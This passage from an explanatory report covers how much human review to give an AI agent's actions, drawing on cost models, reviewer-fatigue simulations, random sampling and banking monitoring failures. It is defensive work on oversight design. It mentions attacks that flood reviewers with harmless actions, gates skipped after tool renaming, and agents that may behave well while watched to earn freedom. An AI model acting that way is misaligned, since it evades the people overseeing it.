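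When L is the harder number to estimate, the company can calculate the smallest loss that would justify the review, which is c/(p × q). With the top tier's figures, that is €1,250. The company doesn't need an exact figure for the loss from leaked salary data if it is confident that a leak would cost more than that.

The rule is less useful for losses that could ruin the company. At ten top-tier actions a day, the agent takes about 2,500 a year, of which five are harmful on average. Reviewers who catch 80% of the harmful actions miss one a year on average. This is an excellent result by the rule's standard, because €5,000 of reviewing prevents €200,000 of losses. But the chance that at least one harmful action gets through in a year is 63%, which is far too high if a single €50,000 loss would bankrupt the company.

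Such a company should start from the chance of ruin it can accept. A second reviewer who also caught 80% of mistakes, independently of the first, would reduce the 63% chance to 18%. The reduction would be smaller if the two reviewers tended to miss the same mistakes. A hard payment limit on the agent's bank credentials would reduce the risk more. If the agent can't pay out more than €10,000 a day, no single mistake can cost €50,000 before someone has a chance to notice it.

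### Dividing a fixed amount of reviewer time

Often the company has more actions worth reviewing than its fixed number of reviewer hours allows. It should then rank actions by the loss that a review prevents per minute, which is p × q × L divided by the minutes the review takes.

| Action and check | Expected loss (p × L) | q | Minutes | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bank details: call the supplier | €240 | 0.9 | 10 | €21.60 |
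| €2,000 payment that doesn't match its order: compare the documents | €40 | 0.9 | 2 | €18.00 |
| €48,000 payment to recently changed bank details: read the invoice | €240 | 0.05 | 2 | €6.00 |
| Routine €900 payment: read the invoice | €0.90 | 0.8 | 2 | €0.36 |

The large payment has six times the expected loss of the mismatched one but ranks below it, because a reviewer who reads the genuine invoice won't see that the account is wrong. A check that could catch the wrong account would move the large payment up the list.

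Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar ranking on a set of 720 written answers from AI models, half of them wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. Ranking by the risk of error alone assigned nearly all the reviews to wrong answers, but only about 43 of those answers could be corrected with the available evidence. When the ranking also accounted for how fixable and how serious each kind of error was, that number rose to about 102.

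The same ranking left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because the most serious kind was also hard to correct. Difficulty of correction matters less at an approval gate, where a reviewer can stop a payment without knowing the right account number. For approvals, q should measure how often reviewers recognise harm, even if they can't repair it. Park and colleagues set the fixability scores themselves and had no human reviewers, so the result supports the logic of the ranking more than any particular gain from it.

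Working down the list can waste time when checks differ in length. Suppose ten minutes remain. A six-minute check would prevent €60 in losses, and two five-minute checks would prevent €45 each. The six-minute check ranks first at €10 a minute, but it leaves four minutes, too few for either of the others. Doing the two shorter checks instead would prevent €90. Finding the best combination is known as the knapsack problem, and software can solve it for a day's worth of approvals. If most checks are short, following the ranking loses little.

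The ranking also shows when to hire more reviewers. If the last check that fits into the day prevents €6 of losses per minute of review and a reviewer costs €0.50 a minute, the company has too few reviewers.

Testing an agent before deployment raises the same problem. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026), Maji and Ghose Chowdhury compared ways to spend 50 test runs. Weighted by impact, repeating the scenarios where failures seemed likely and serious found 86% of the failures that a perfectly informed tester could have found. Spreading the runs evenly found 25%. The advantage shrank as the number of runs grew.

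### When reviewers tire

So far q, the detection rate, has stayed at 0.8 however many actions a person reviews. In practice it falls, as it did for Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts, so extra reviews make a person's other reviews less reliable. If the company sent the 90 middle-tier actions to the people who review the top tier, and this lowered their detection rate on top-tier actions from 80% to 70%, the top tier would lose another €100 a day. Even without that loss, the extra reviews would cost €36 more than the losses they prevent.

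Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the rest. Actions at or above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, whose reliability after ℓ reviews was

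r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays at 20% after that.

| Capacity | Best share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer gets everything |
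|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, sending the reviewer 80 of the 125 actions lets through 42% of the dangerous ones, while sending all 125 lets through 57%. The 45 unreviewed actions include some dangerous ones, but leaving them out keeps the reviewer fresher for the rest.

This is a simulation with no human participants. Turan chose the formula without fitting it to data and says that the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. The percentages also depend on an unusual mix of actions, two-thirds of them dangerous. The assumption that a fresh reviewer never errs is optimistic too, given that Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The simulation therefore supports the claim that too much review can reduce safety, but it doesn't show that a company should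 send 64% of its actions to a person.

The result also depends on the order of review. In Turan's formula, only the reviews that come before an action affect how reliably the reviewer judges it. If the reviewer took the riskiest actions first, adding safer ones at the end of the queue couldn't make the earlier decisions less reliable. The reviewer can't reorder the actions of a coding agent that waits for each answer, but a company that pays its suppliers' invoices once a day can sort the whole batch by risk before review begins.

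Turan's guard also shows how the decision can depend on the weight given to each kind of error. Turan counted letting through an action that should be blocked as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Because the scores separated safe from dangerous actions poorly, the policy with the lowest total penalty, assuming a reviewer who never tires, was to send almost everything to a person. With a smaller ratio, fewer actions would have been sent. For the invoice agent, the ratio of L to c is 25 in the low tier and 25,000 in the top tier, so a single ratio for all actions would be badly wrong for at least one tier.

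An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by surrounding one malicious action with harmless ones. In another simulation at a capacity of 25, Turan compared a strict policy, which sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, with a looser one that sent 26%. Under the strict policy, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. Under the looser policy, its chance stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions, but with 250 it reached the same ceiling as under the strict policy, about 80%. Sending fewer actions to people therefore delays such an attack but doesn't stop it. A sudden rise in requests from one agent should be a reason to pause that agent.

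Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. Agreement among the three, corrected for chance, was only 0.52 out of 1. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Some of this disagreement was built in, because the model was told to take different attitudes, and the figure doesn't measure how often human reviewers disagree.

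If reviewers disagree about whether deploying to a test server is harmful, p and q have no definite values until the company writes down its standard. This is less of a problem for the invoice agent, because the company eventually discovers that it paid a forged account.

### Why the lowest tier still needs random checks

By the basic rule, nobody should review the 900 low-tier actions, since each €2 check prevents less than half a cent of loss. But that conclusion depends on the company's estimates of p and L, and if nobody ever reviews these actions, the company won't find out if the estimates are wrong. Papadakis notes a similar condition on Deming's criterion, which assumes that the factory continuously monitors its process even when it doesn't inspect the parts.

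Random checks can find misgraded actions. Suppose the company put a general tool for opening files in the low tier, and the agent sometimes uses it to open the payroll file. The loss is then far more than €50, and a person who reads a sample of the log may spot the mistake. These checks can happen after the action, so they don't delay the agent.

Random checks also give an estimate of the error rate, even if they find no faults. If a share p of actions is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so if n checks find no faults, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons reporting new operations with no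 deaths or complications.

At 20 checks a day, the company would have 60 clean checks after three days, which would put the fault rate below 5%. That is enough to confirm that human review of the whole tier isn't worthwhile, if a fault really costs €50. Confirming the assumed rate of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean checks, or six years, but the company doesn't need that precision.

Misgrading is harder to rule out. Even if 300 checks over three weeks find no misgraded actions, up to 1% of the tier could still be misgraded. That would be up to nine actions a day, nearly as many as the whole top tier contains. The company can improve its chances of finding them by checking some actions from every tool, and by checking more often those tools that are new or can reach sensitive data. Sampling actions in proportion to their value would also find large errors sooner.

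A clean sample is weaker evidence if the checkers miss faults. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the checkers notice only a share q of faults, the bound after n clean checks becomes 3/(q × n). For 300 clean checks, it is 1.25% if they notice 80% of faults, but more than 7% if they notice only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked.

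The upper bound is also a poor substitute for p in the basic rule. Suppose 600 checks of middle-tier actions find no harm. Using the bound of 0.5% as p gives a benefit of €8 per human review, so the company would review everything, though the true rate is probably much lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can make later decisions worse. It recommends using the whole range of plausible rates, along with whatever else is known.

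Whether a human review is worth its €2 cost can depend on what the company assumes about the error rate before it sees any data. If it treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, its average estimate after 600 clean checks is 1 in 602, and a review is worth €2.66, which is more than it costs. Another standard assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high rates, halves the estimate and lowers the value to €1.33, which is less than the cost. The company's records of errors from before it used an agent would be a better starting point than either assumption.

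### Can an agent earn less review?

It seems natural to supervise a new agent closely and relax as it proves itself, as a manager would with a new employee. Meta does this with RADAR, which accepts an AI agent's code changes only if the agent's instructions have a clean 60-day record. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a system for running scientific computing jobs with AI agents, applies the idea to one class of action at a time. Its agents need approval for every job they submit. Dropping that requirement for a class such as resubmitting repaired jobs would take evidence that the agents can do it reliably without correction.

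*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) sets exact conditions for giving an agent more freedom in a skill. The share of its latest batch of outputs that people had to correct must be small enough, and smaller than it was three batches earlier. A person must also authorise the change. If the share later rises too far, the system automatically withdraws the freedom. Taken literally, the requirement that the share fall would hold back an agent that never needed correcting, because its share would already be zero. Weber and Taneja's pilot measured the quality of written advice and didn't test whether these conditions prevent harm.

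They also point out that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend planting occasional errors to find out. Without such a test, a tired reviewer who approves everything would give the agent a perfect record.

For decades, factories have reduced inspection after a run of good results. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a plan by H. F. Dodge in which an inspector checks every item until a set number in a row are free of defects, then checks only a fraction. After finding a single defect, the inspector goes back to checking every item. The US military standard *MIL-STD-1916* allows reduced inspection after ten accepted batches in a row, but only if production is steady, and requires normal inspection again if production becomes irregular.

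These plans rely on each item being much like the last. In the US rules on inspecting food containers, eCFR's *§ 42.120 Description and qualification* allows inspectors to skip batches only when they can expect all batches to be of essentially the same quality. Under a related rule that FindLaw reproduces, a clean record counts only for one applicant at one production site. An agent's tasks vary far more than cans from one factory, and fraudsters choose which tasks to interfere with.

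Under the rule of three, the company needs 2,400 clean reviews to be 95% confident that a middle-tier action is harmful less often than the break-even rate of one in 800. At 90 reviews a day, that takes 27 working days. The top tier's break-even rate is one in 20,000, which requires 60,000 clean reviews, or 24 years at ten a day. Using an average estimate instead of the 95% upper bound would shorten this to between four and eight years, depending on the starting assumption. The company can therefore build a record that justifies relaxing review of routine payments within weeks, but it can't realistically do so for the largest ones.

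The agent's 225,000 low-tier actions each year don't fill that gap. Good conduct on small actions is some evidence about errors that don't depend on the stakes, since an agent that misreads account numbers will probably misread them on €40 invoices too. But it is little evidence of how the agent will handle forged letters, which a fraudster will save for a large payment, or decisions that never come up in small actions, such as whether to accept new bank details. A dishonest employee or a deceptive agent could also behave well on small matters to get access to large ones.

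A record may lose its value when the system changes. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that an assessment covers a particular configuration, including the model's weights, its standing instructions and the way it retrieves information. Changing any of these can invalidate part of the evidence. A company may not know about a change, because a provider can update a model without changing its name.

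Starting again from zero after a small change would be too pessimistic. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007), which covers engineering in general, suggests starting from the old system's reliability and having experts estimate how much the change affects it. That estimate is hard to make for AI models, so the new model needs its own tests. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for overseeing coding agents, would rerun a standard set of tasks after changes such as a model upgrade and automatically reduce the agent's freedom if the results get worse.

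Old logs can reduce the testing a change needs. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) replay recorded sessions under a proposed change. If a new model takes the same actions as the old one throughout a session, the recorded outcome still applies. Once the actions differ, the log no longer shows what would happen next, and the company has to run the rest of the session from a saved state. They tested this on two new gates that refused risky commands and let the agent try again. A log of 7,200 sessions alone wasn't enough to decide whether either gate was safe. Rerunning only the sessions that each gate interrupted led to the same decisions as a live test, with half as many calls to the agent.

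Their analysis also shows a problem with removing an approval gate because an agent has a good record. A log made under a strict gate doesn't show what the blocked actions would have caused. The agent may also have known someone was checking, and it might act differently once it learns that nobody is. The invoice company could first review half of routine payments, then one in ten, choosing them at random and not telling the agent which ones. If it found a harmful payment in the sample or switched to a new model, it would return to full review until the agent had built another clean record.

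## What has banking learned from tiered monitoring?

American banks have treated large cash transactions differently from small ones since 1972, when the US Treasury began requiring reports on the large ones. Regulators have since added rules for split transactions, suspicious patterns and risky customers. Like the invoice company, a bank handles far more transactions than its staff could review. When a bank's checks fail badly, regulators and courts often publish a detailed account of why.

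### Cash reports, suspicious patterns and structuring

A US bank must report cash deposits and withdrawals of more than $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. This currency transaction report names the person who handled the cash and the person they acted for. It is a form of logging rather than an approval gate, because the transaction goes ahead as usual and the bank has 15 days to file.

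A fixed threshold is easy to avoid, since someone with $12,000 can make three deposits of $4,000. In 1987 the Treasury responded by requiring banks to add such transactions together. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in or out on one business day. The total must include transactions at other branches and cash machines.

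Adding transactions together works only if the bank knows who is making them. People can pay cash into someone else's account, and some banks that GAO interviewed take the depositor's details every time, some start at $500, and three large banks do so only above $10,000. A courier who pays $4,000 into each of three people's accounts at one of those banks may look like three unrelated depositors.

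Someone who spreads the $12,000 over three days stays below the daily threshold for a cash report. Banks have to catch this with a second report, the suspicious activity report, which Congress authorised in 1992. It covers transactions that may involve a crime or that seem designed to avoid a cash report. The usual minimum is $5,000 for banks and $2,000 for businesses such as money-transfer shops. The bank has to judge the pattern, because a restaurant that deposits $9,000 every Monday may have busy weekends. It normally has 30 days to file after it detects the activity, and it must not tell the customer about the report.

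Splitting cash transactions to avoid a report is also a crime, called structuring, even if the money comes from a legal source. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and brought $100,000 in cash to pay part of it. When the casino said it would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the law punished only "willful" violations, and the government had not shown that he knew structuring was illegal.

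Congress removed that obstacle later the same year. Prosecutors now must prove that a person knew about the reporting rule and split the cash to evade it, but not that the person knew splitting it was a crime.

The threshold is useful even though criminals know what it is. Many law enforcement officials GAO interviewed said that avoiding cash reports forces criminals into behaviour that is easier to detect in other ways. Banks and other firms reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023.

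Some of those reports concern people who did nothing wrong. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes much of this system, lists transactions below the $10,000 threshold among the most common reasons for suspicious activity reports. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators clarified that a bank does not have to file a report merely because a transaction is close to $10,000.

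### How much use does anyone make of the reports?

Financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports in the ten fiscal years to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal in that time. The volume is high partly because the reporting threshold has stayed at $10,000 since 1972. GAO calculated that a threshold adjusted for inflation would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

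The reports outside the 5.4% may still have been useful. Investigators mostly search the database for a name, and a report can be worth keeping even if that name never comes up. In GAO's survey, an estimated 96% of agencies had used cash reports in the previous three years. However, 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% said they could have done so about as efficiently. This suggests that, for most agencies, the large, cheap log of cash reports adds only a little to the smaller set of suspicious activity reports, which rely on judgement.

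How often people open a record is also a poor measure of its value. In 2023, agencies opened 52% of the reports that named more than 50 parties, compared with 2.3% of all reports. GAO warns that longer reports may be opened more often because they match more searches, and some officials said these reports were hard to interpret.

Evidence on results is mixed. According to the Cato Institute (2026), 9.2% of criminal investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began with a cash report and 11.7% with a suspicious activity report. Investigators also use the reports in cases that began in other ways. CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* cites the agency's figure of a 98% conviction rate over three years in cases that used bank filings. That figure can't show how much the filings helped without a conviction rate for similar cases that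 didn't use them.

Suspicious activity reports add to banks' costs because a person has to look into each alert. The best-known figures come from a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group that wants lighter rules. In 2017, 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports. That percentage understates how many reports investigators use, because they can use a report without contacting the bank.

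An alert that leads nowhere is usually a false alarm, but even well-tuned software can produce a high share of false alarms. At the error rates assumed earlier, the invoice agent takes about one harmful action every five days. A reviewer that catches 80% of harmful actions and stops only 0.4% of harmless ones would raise four false alarms a day and one true alarm about every six days. About 4% of its alarms would be true, close to the share of the banks' alerts that led to a report. Even with a good reviewer, most of the alarms a company receives will probably be false.

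Nobody knows the corresponding miss rate, because banks rarely learn which of the transactions they let through were criminal. They also hear little about which reports helped. Orrick (2026), a law firm, says a congressional subcommittee discussed in June whether banks should get more of this feedback. The invoice company gets better feedback, since a supplier who hasn't been paid will complain.

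Banks have an incentive to file too many reports. A bank can face a large fine for a report it didn't file, while a needless one only means extra paperwork for the bank and wasted time for an investigator. Banks also leave exemptions largely unused. US banks may stop filing cash reports on some low-risk customers, such as companies listed on a major stock exchange, but representatives of large and regional banks generally told GAO that exempting a customer took more time and carried more legal risk than filing. Staff who supervise AI agents would probably behave the same way if moving an action to a lower tier required a form and an annual review, while clicking "approve" took a second.

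### Lighter and heavier checks by customer and product

The cash threshold is based on the size of a transaction, regardless of who makes it. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, asks countries and banks to consider both. Under its risk-based approach, a bank assesses the risk of each customer, product, country and means of delivery, and adjusts its checks accordingly.

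For a basic account with low limits, the bank might confirm the customer's identity after opening the account and update its records less often. For a foreign politician, it must get approval from senior management, establish where the person's wealth came from, and monitor the account more closely. If the bank suspects money laundering, the standards rule out simplified checks, even for a customer graded low-risk. An agent's tiers could work the same way. A €900 payment can usually go ahead immediately, but it should wait if the invoice arrived in an email that also tried to give the agent instructions.

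In practice, many banks applied heavy checks to nearly everyone, which kept some poorer people from getting accounts. In February 2025 the task force revised its standards, telling countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower.

The US government is moving in a similar direction. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' compliance programmes, which it says would focus them on the most useful information about the most serious threats (FinCEN, 2026). JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* quotes FinCEN's admission in the proposal that a bank cannot detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. Once a bank has set up a proper programme, regulators would generally take major action only over "significant or systemic failures". That should reduce defensive reporting, although critics fear weaker supervision.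 The overhaul was still a proposal in late October, according to Haque's *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (2026).

Politicians also want to raise the thresholds. The US House of Representatives' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) would raise the cash-report threshold to $30,000, less than half the inflation-adjusted figure, and update it every five years. A House committee approved the bill by 30 votes to 24 in January, according to ICBA (2026), a trade group for community banks. A Senate bill described by The Washington Times (2025) would set the same cash threshold and raise those for suspicious activity reports from $2,000 to $3,000 and from $5,000 to $10,000. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the Treasury was considering higher thresholds that would take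 into account how long a bank has known its customer.

FinCEN has lowered the reporting threshold where it thinks the risk is greatest. Certain money services businesses near the Mexican border in Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more (Blankenship, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, 2026). In November, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a broader plan to lower the recordkeeping threshold for some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250 (EconoTimes, *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*, 2026).

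Thresholds of $1,000 in one place and perhaps $30,000 elsewhere make sense under the expected-loss rule, because smaller amounts are worth checking where harm is more likely. The invoice company could likewise hold payments of €500 or more to new suppliers and €5,000 or more to suppliers it has used for ten years.

### TD Bank and the transactions nobody monitored

In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking the law on bank monitoring and to conspiring to commit money laundering. Its automated monitoring had left out all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (the network that carries most American wages and bill payments), most cheques and many other types of transaction. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* reports that this left 92% of transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored from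 January 2018 to April 2024.

The bank did this deliberately. Its senior executives kept to what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", and the bank added no new monitoring scenarios from 2014 to 2022, even as it introduced new products. According to the US Department of Justice, the failures enabled three money laundering networks, one of which had help from five bank employees.

TD Bank's mistakes were choosing what to leave out of monitoring based on its budget and keeping those exemptions for years after it knew of the gaps. Exempting whole classes of low-risk transactions was not in itself a mistake.

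An exempt class can also become more dangerous once people know about it. FinCEN describes an employee who took bribes in 2021 to open accounts for shell companies, which then moved millions of dollars through a high-risk country. The bank knew it lacked proper controls on this kind of activity. When a company stops monitoring a class of actions, the error rate may therefore rise above what it measured earlier, which is another reason for random checks in the lowest tier.

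FinCEN also found that the bank had wilfully failed to file suspicious activity reports on about $1.5 billion of transactions. That is about 0.008% of the $18.3 trillion, close to the one in 10,000 assumed for the invoice agent's reading and looking up. The comparison is rough because some of those transactions may have been in monitored classes and investigators probably didn't find everything. But it shows how much harm can accumulate in a class where nearly every transaction is innocent. Adeyemo (2024), in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of the Treasury Wally Adeyemo at Press Conference*, said the bank had facilitated more than $400 million in transactions for criminals selling fentanyl and other drugs.

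The bank agreed to pay a $1.43 billion penalty and forfeit $452.4 million to the Justice Department, and to pay FinCEN $1.3 billion. The bank admitted the facts in its plea agreement with the Justice Department but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings (ABA Banking Journal, 2024).

### Commonwealth Bank and the code that changed

Commonwealth Bank of Australia had a suitable rule, but its software stopped applying it to most of the deposits it was meant to cover. In May 2012 the bank introduced machines that counted cash and credited it to an account at once, ready for transfer abroad. The machines accepted up to A$20,000 per deposit (ifa's *Commonwealth Bank to pay $700m AUSTRAC penalty* (2018)), and depositors could remain anonymous. Australian law requires banks to report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more within ten business days.

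The Federal Court of Australia's 2018 judgment in the case that the regulator, AUSTRAC, brought against the bank describes how the bank introduced a new transaction code for cash deposits but did not update the program that searched for reportable ones. From November 2012 to September 2015, it failed to report 53,506 deposits on time, worth A$624.7 million. These were about 95% of the reportable deposits made through its deposit machines. The bank noticed only when AUSTRAC pointed out anomalies in the bank's reports.

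The remaining 5%, about 2,800 deposits over nearly three years, may have helped to hide the fault, because reports from the machines never stopped completely. A simple comparison of the number of reports with the cash going through the machines would probably have revealed the gap. Monthly deposits grew from about A$870,000 in the first month, with five machines, to about A$1.7 billion in May 2017, with 805.

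Most of the late reports concerned deposits with no known link to crime, but 1,656 of the reports, or 3%, concerned deposits connected with money laundering syndicates under police investigation. Those deposits totalled about A$17.5 million.

The same fault could easily occur in an agent's approval gate. Suppose the invoice company's gate holds calls to a tool named `pay_supplier`, and an update replaces that tool with `pay_supplier_v2`. If the gate lets unlisted tools through, large payments go through without approval and nobody sees an error message. A gate that holds unlisted tools by default, as Yan's program does, would create some annoying approval requests after each update but would not let payments through unreviewed. The company should also compare the approvals in its log with the large payments on its bank statement.

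A second fault affected Commonwealth Bank's search for suspicious patterns. When the bank merged data from two systems, some fields stayed empty, and for three years alerts did not always appear for 778,370 accounts. The court said nobody could know how many transactions had gone unmonitored.

Even when alerts worked, people didn't always act on them. The bank repeatedly identified obvious structuring and failed to report it. On 40 occasions it failed to report on time because it had already reported similar activity on the same account within the previous three months. The repetition was part of the evidence in these cases, although suppressing repeated alerts is a sensible way to reduce a reviewer's workload.

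The court approved a penalty of A$700 million and found that none of the breaches was deliberate. Banking Day's *CBA pays $700m to shut down money laundering case* attributes A$125 million of the penalty to the late reports and A$100 million to the accounts, the two problems caused by software faults.

### How European payments skip the extra check

European payment rules are closer to an approval gate, because the check comes before the money moves. Customers normally have to confirm an electronic payment with two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Technical standards that took effect in September 2019 let payment providers skip this check for small amounts.

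A contactless payment in a shop can go through without the full check if it is for €50 or less. The provider must also apply a running limit of either €150 in total or five payments in a row since the last full check. For online payments, the limits are €30 each and either €100 in total or five in a row. If the provider uses the five-payment limit for contactless payments, a thief with a stolen card could spend at most €250 that way before having to pass the full check.

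Providers may exempt larger online payments if their fraud rate is low enough and real-time analysis finds nothing unusual, such as an odd location or spending pattern.

| Largest exempt payment | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, bank transfers | Rate × payment, cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% | €0.05 |

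The last column is the highest permitted fraud rate multiplied by the largest exempt payment, which is roughly an expected loss. It stays at or below 15 cents because the permitted fraud rate falls as payments get larger. Under the rule, a provider with a good enough record can do less checking, but the record must be much better when more money is at risk.

The exemption also ends automatically. A provider whose fraud rate exceeds the limit for two quarters in a row must stop using the exemption immediately. It may start again after one quarter at or below the limit.

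A provider's fraud rate can be low even when fraud on its exempt payments is high, because the provider calculates the rate from the value of all its online payments of that type, including those that went through the full check. If it exempts a tenth of its payments by value, and fraud is 0.5% on those and 0.02% on the rest, its overall rate is 0.068%. It could then exempt card payments of up to €100, although the fraud rate on its exempt payments is nearly four times the permitted rate. A company that relaxes review for an agent should therefore measure errors in unreviewed actions separately.

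Payment providers can calculate a fraud rate because customers see their statements and complain about payments they didn't make. Many of an agent's actions aren't seen by anyone outside who would report a mistake. If an agent wrongly edits a supplier's delivery notes, it may be months before anyone notices.

Britain inherited these rules and has since relaxed them. It raised the limit for a contactless payment to £100 in 2021, and since March 2026 it has let providers set their own limits. EU negotiators reached a provisional deal in November 2025 on a regulation to replace the law on which the European standards are based.

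### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, which created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, one of two British regulators that fined the company, traces the error through each control.

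The trader did check the basket's size, but looked at a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader saw the expected number and carried on, although other fields on the screen showed the true value.

A single pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest were soft. The options were "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose to override without scrolling down. The overridden warnings included one about the basket's total value, but because price data was missing, it showed only a message that the value could not be found. A last pop-up showed the remaining total as about $196 billion, and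 the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them on entry | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system rejected them | 7 | $7bn |
| The trading system suspended them after they began to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| No control stopped them before the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

The trading system spread its sales over the day, which limited the damage. The trader discovered the error and cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it, by which time the system had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The two regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million.

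The hard blocks stopped only part of the basket because they applied to each order separately. The value limit was $2 billion per order, and the average order in the mistaken basket was worth about $1.3 billion. A basket of 349 orders could have reached $698 billion without triggering that limit. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the London desk had none. The FCA concluded that such a block would have prevented the incident. The invoice company would have the same gap if it limited each payment to €2,000 but didn't limit the day's total.

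Citigroup added a basket limit of $4 billion within two weeks and reduced the limit per order to $250 million. The basket limit is still 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so it would not block a tenfold error, and catching one would depend on the soft warnings. A hard block has to be high enough to allow unusual but legitimate trades, which leaves a wide range where only a person's attention can catch an error.

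Asking the trader to type in the intended value might have helped, because the software could then have compared $58 million with $196 billion. More warnings would not have helped, and neither would displaying the right total, since the last pop-up did that. An approval screen for agents could likewise ask the approver to type in the intended value of a large payment. Missing data should also stop an action, as it does in Claude Code when the classifier fails to return a verdict.

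Two Citigroup teams were supposed to watch trades as they happened. One was covering for colleagues on leave and didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The other used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team didn't email the first one until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Citigroup had raised that limit from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed the change. The company could have avoided this by giving the looser limit an end date, which would also suit a temporary exemption for an AI agent.

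An earlier incident shows that blocking part of a transaction can do harm. In May 2018 Citigroup had to buy and sell 3.5 million shares for a client at the same time so that the orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because they were too large. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part before the closing auction ended, but they noticed the rejected sale only afterwards. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority notes that the monitoring screen neither linked related orders nor ranked alerts by size.

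Agents also take actions that depend on each other. If the invoice agent cancels a duplicate payment and issues a corrected one, and the gate holds only the new payment, the supplier gets nothing until someone responds. Approving or refusing both actions together would be safer.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Banks often know their customers for years, so they can compare a transaction with a long history. An agent's history is usually much shorter. But a bank sees little more than the movement of money, while the invoice company can see the invoice, the instructions and every tool call that led to a payment. The company can therefore often check whether a payment is justified, whereas a bank could only tell whether it was unusual.

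US banks add up transactions by person, and one person can't easily become several. An AI agent can hand parts of a task to helper agents in seconds, so a separate total for each agent would miss what they do together. A company using agents would also have to keep totals by task, supplier and account.

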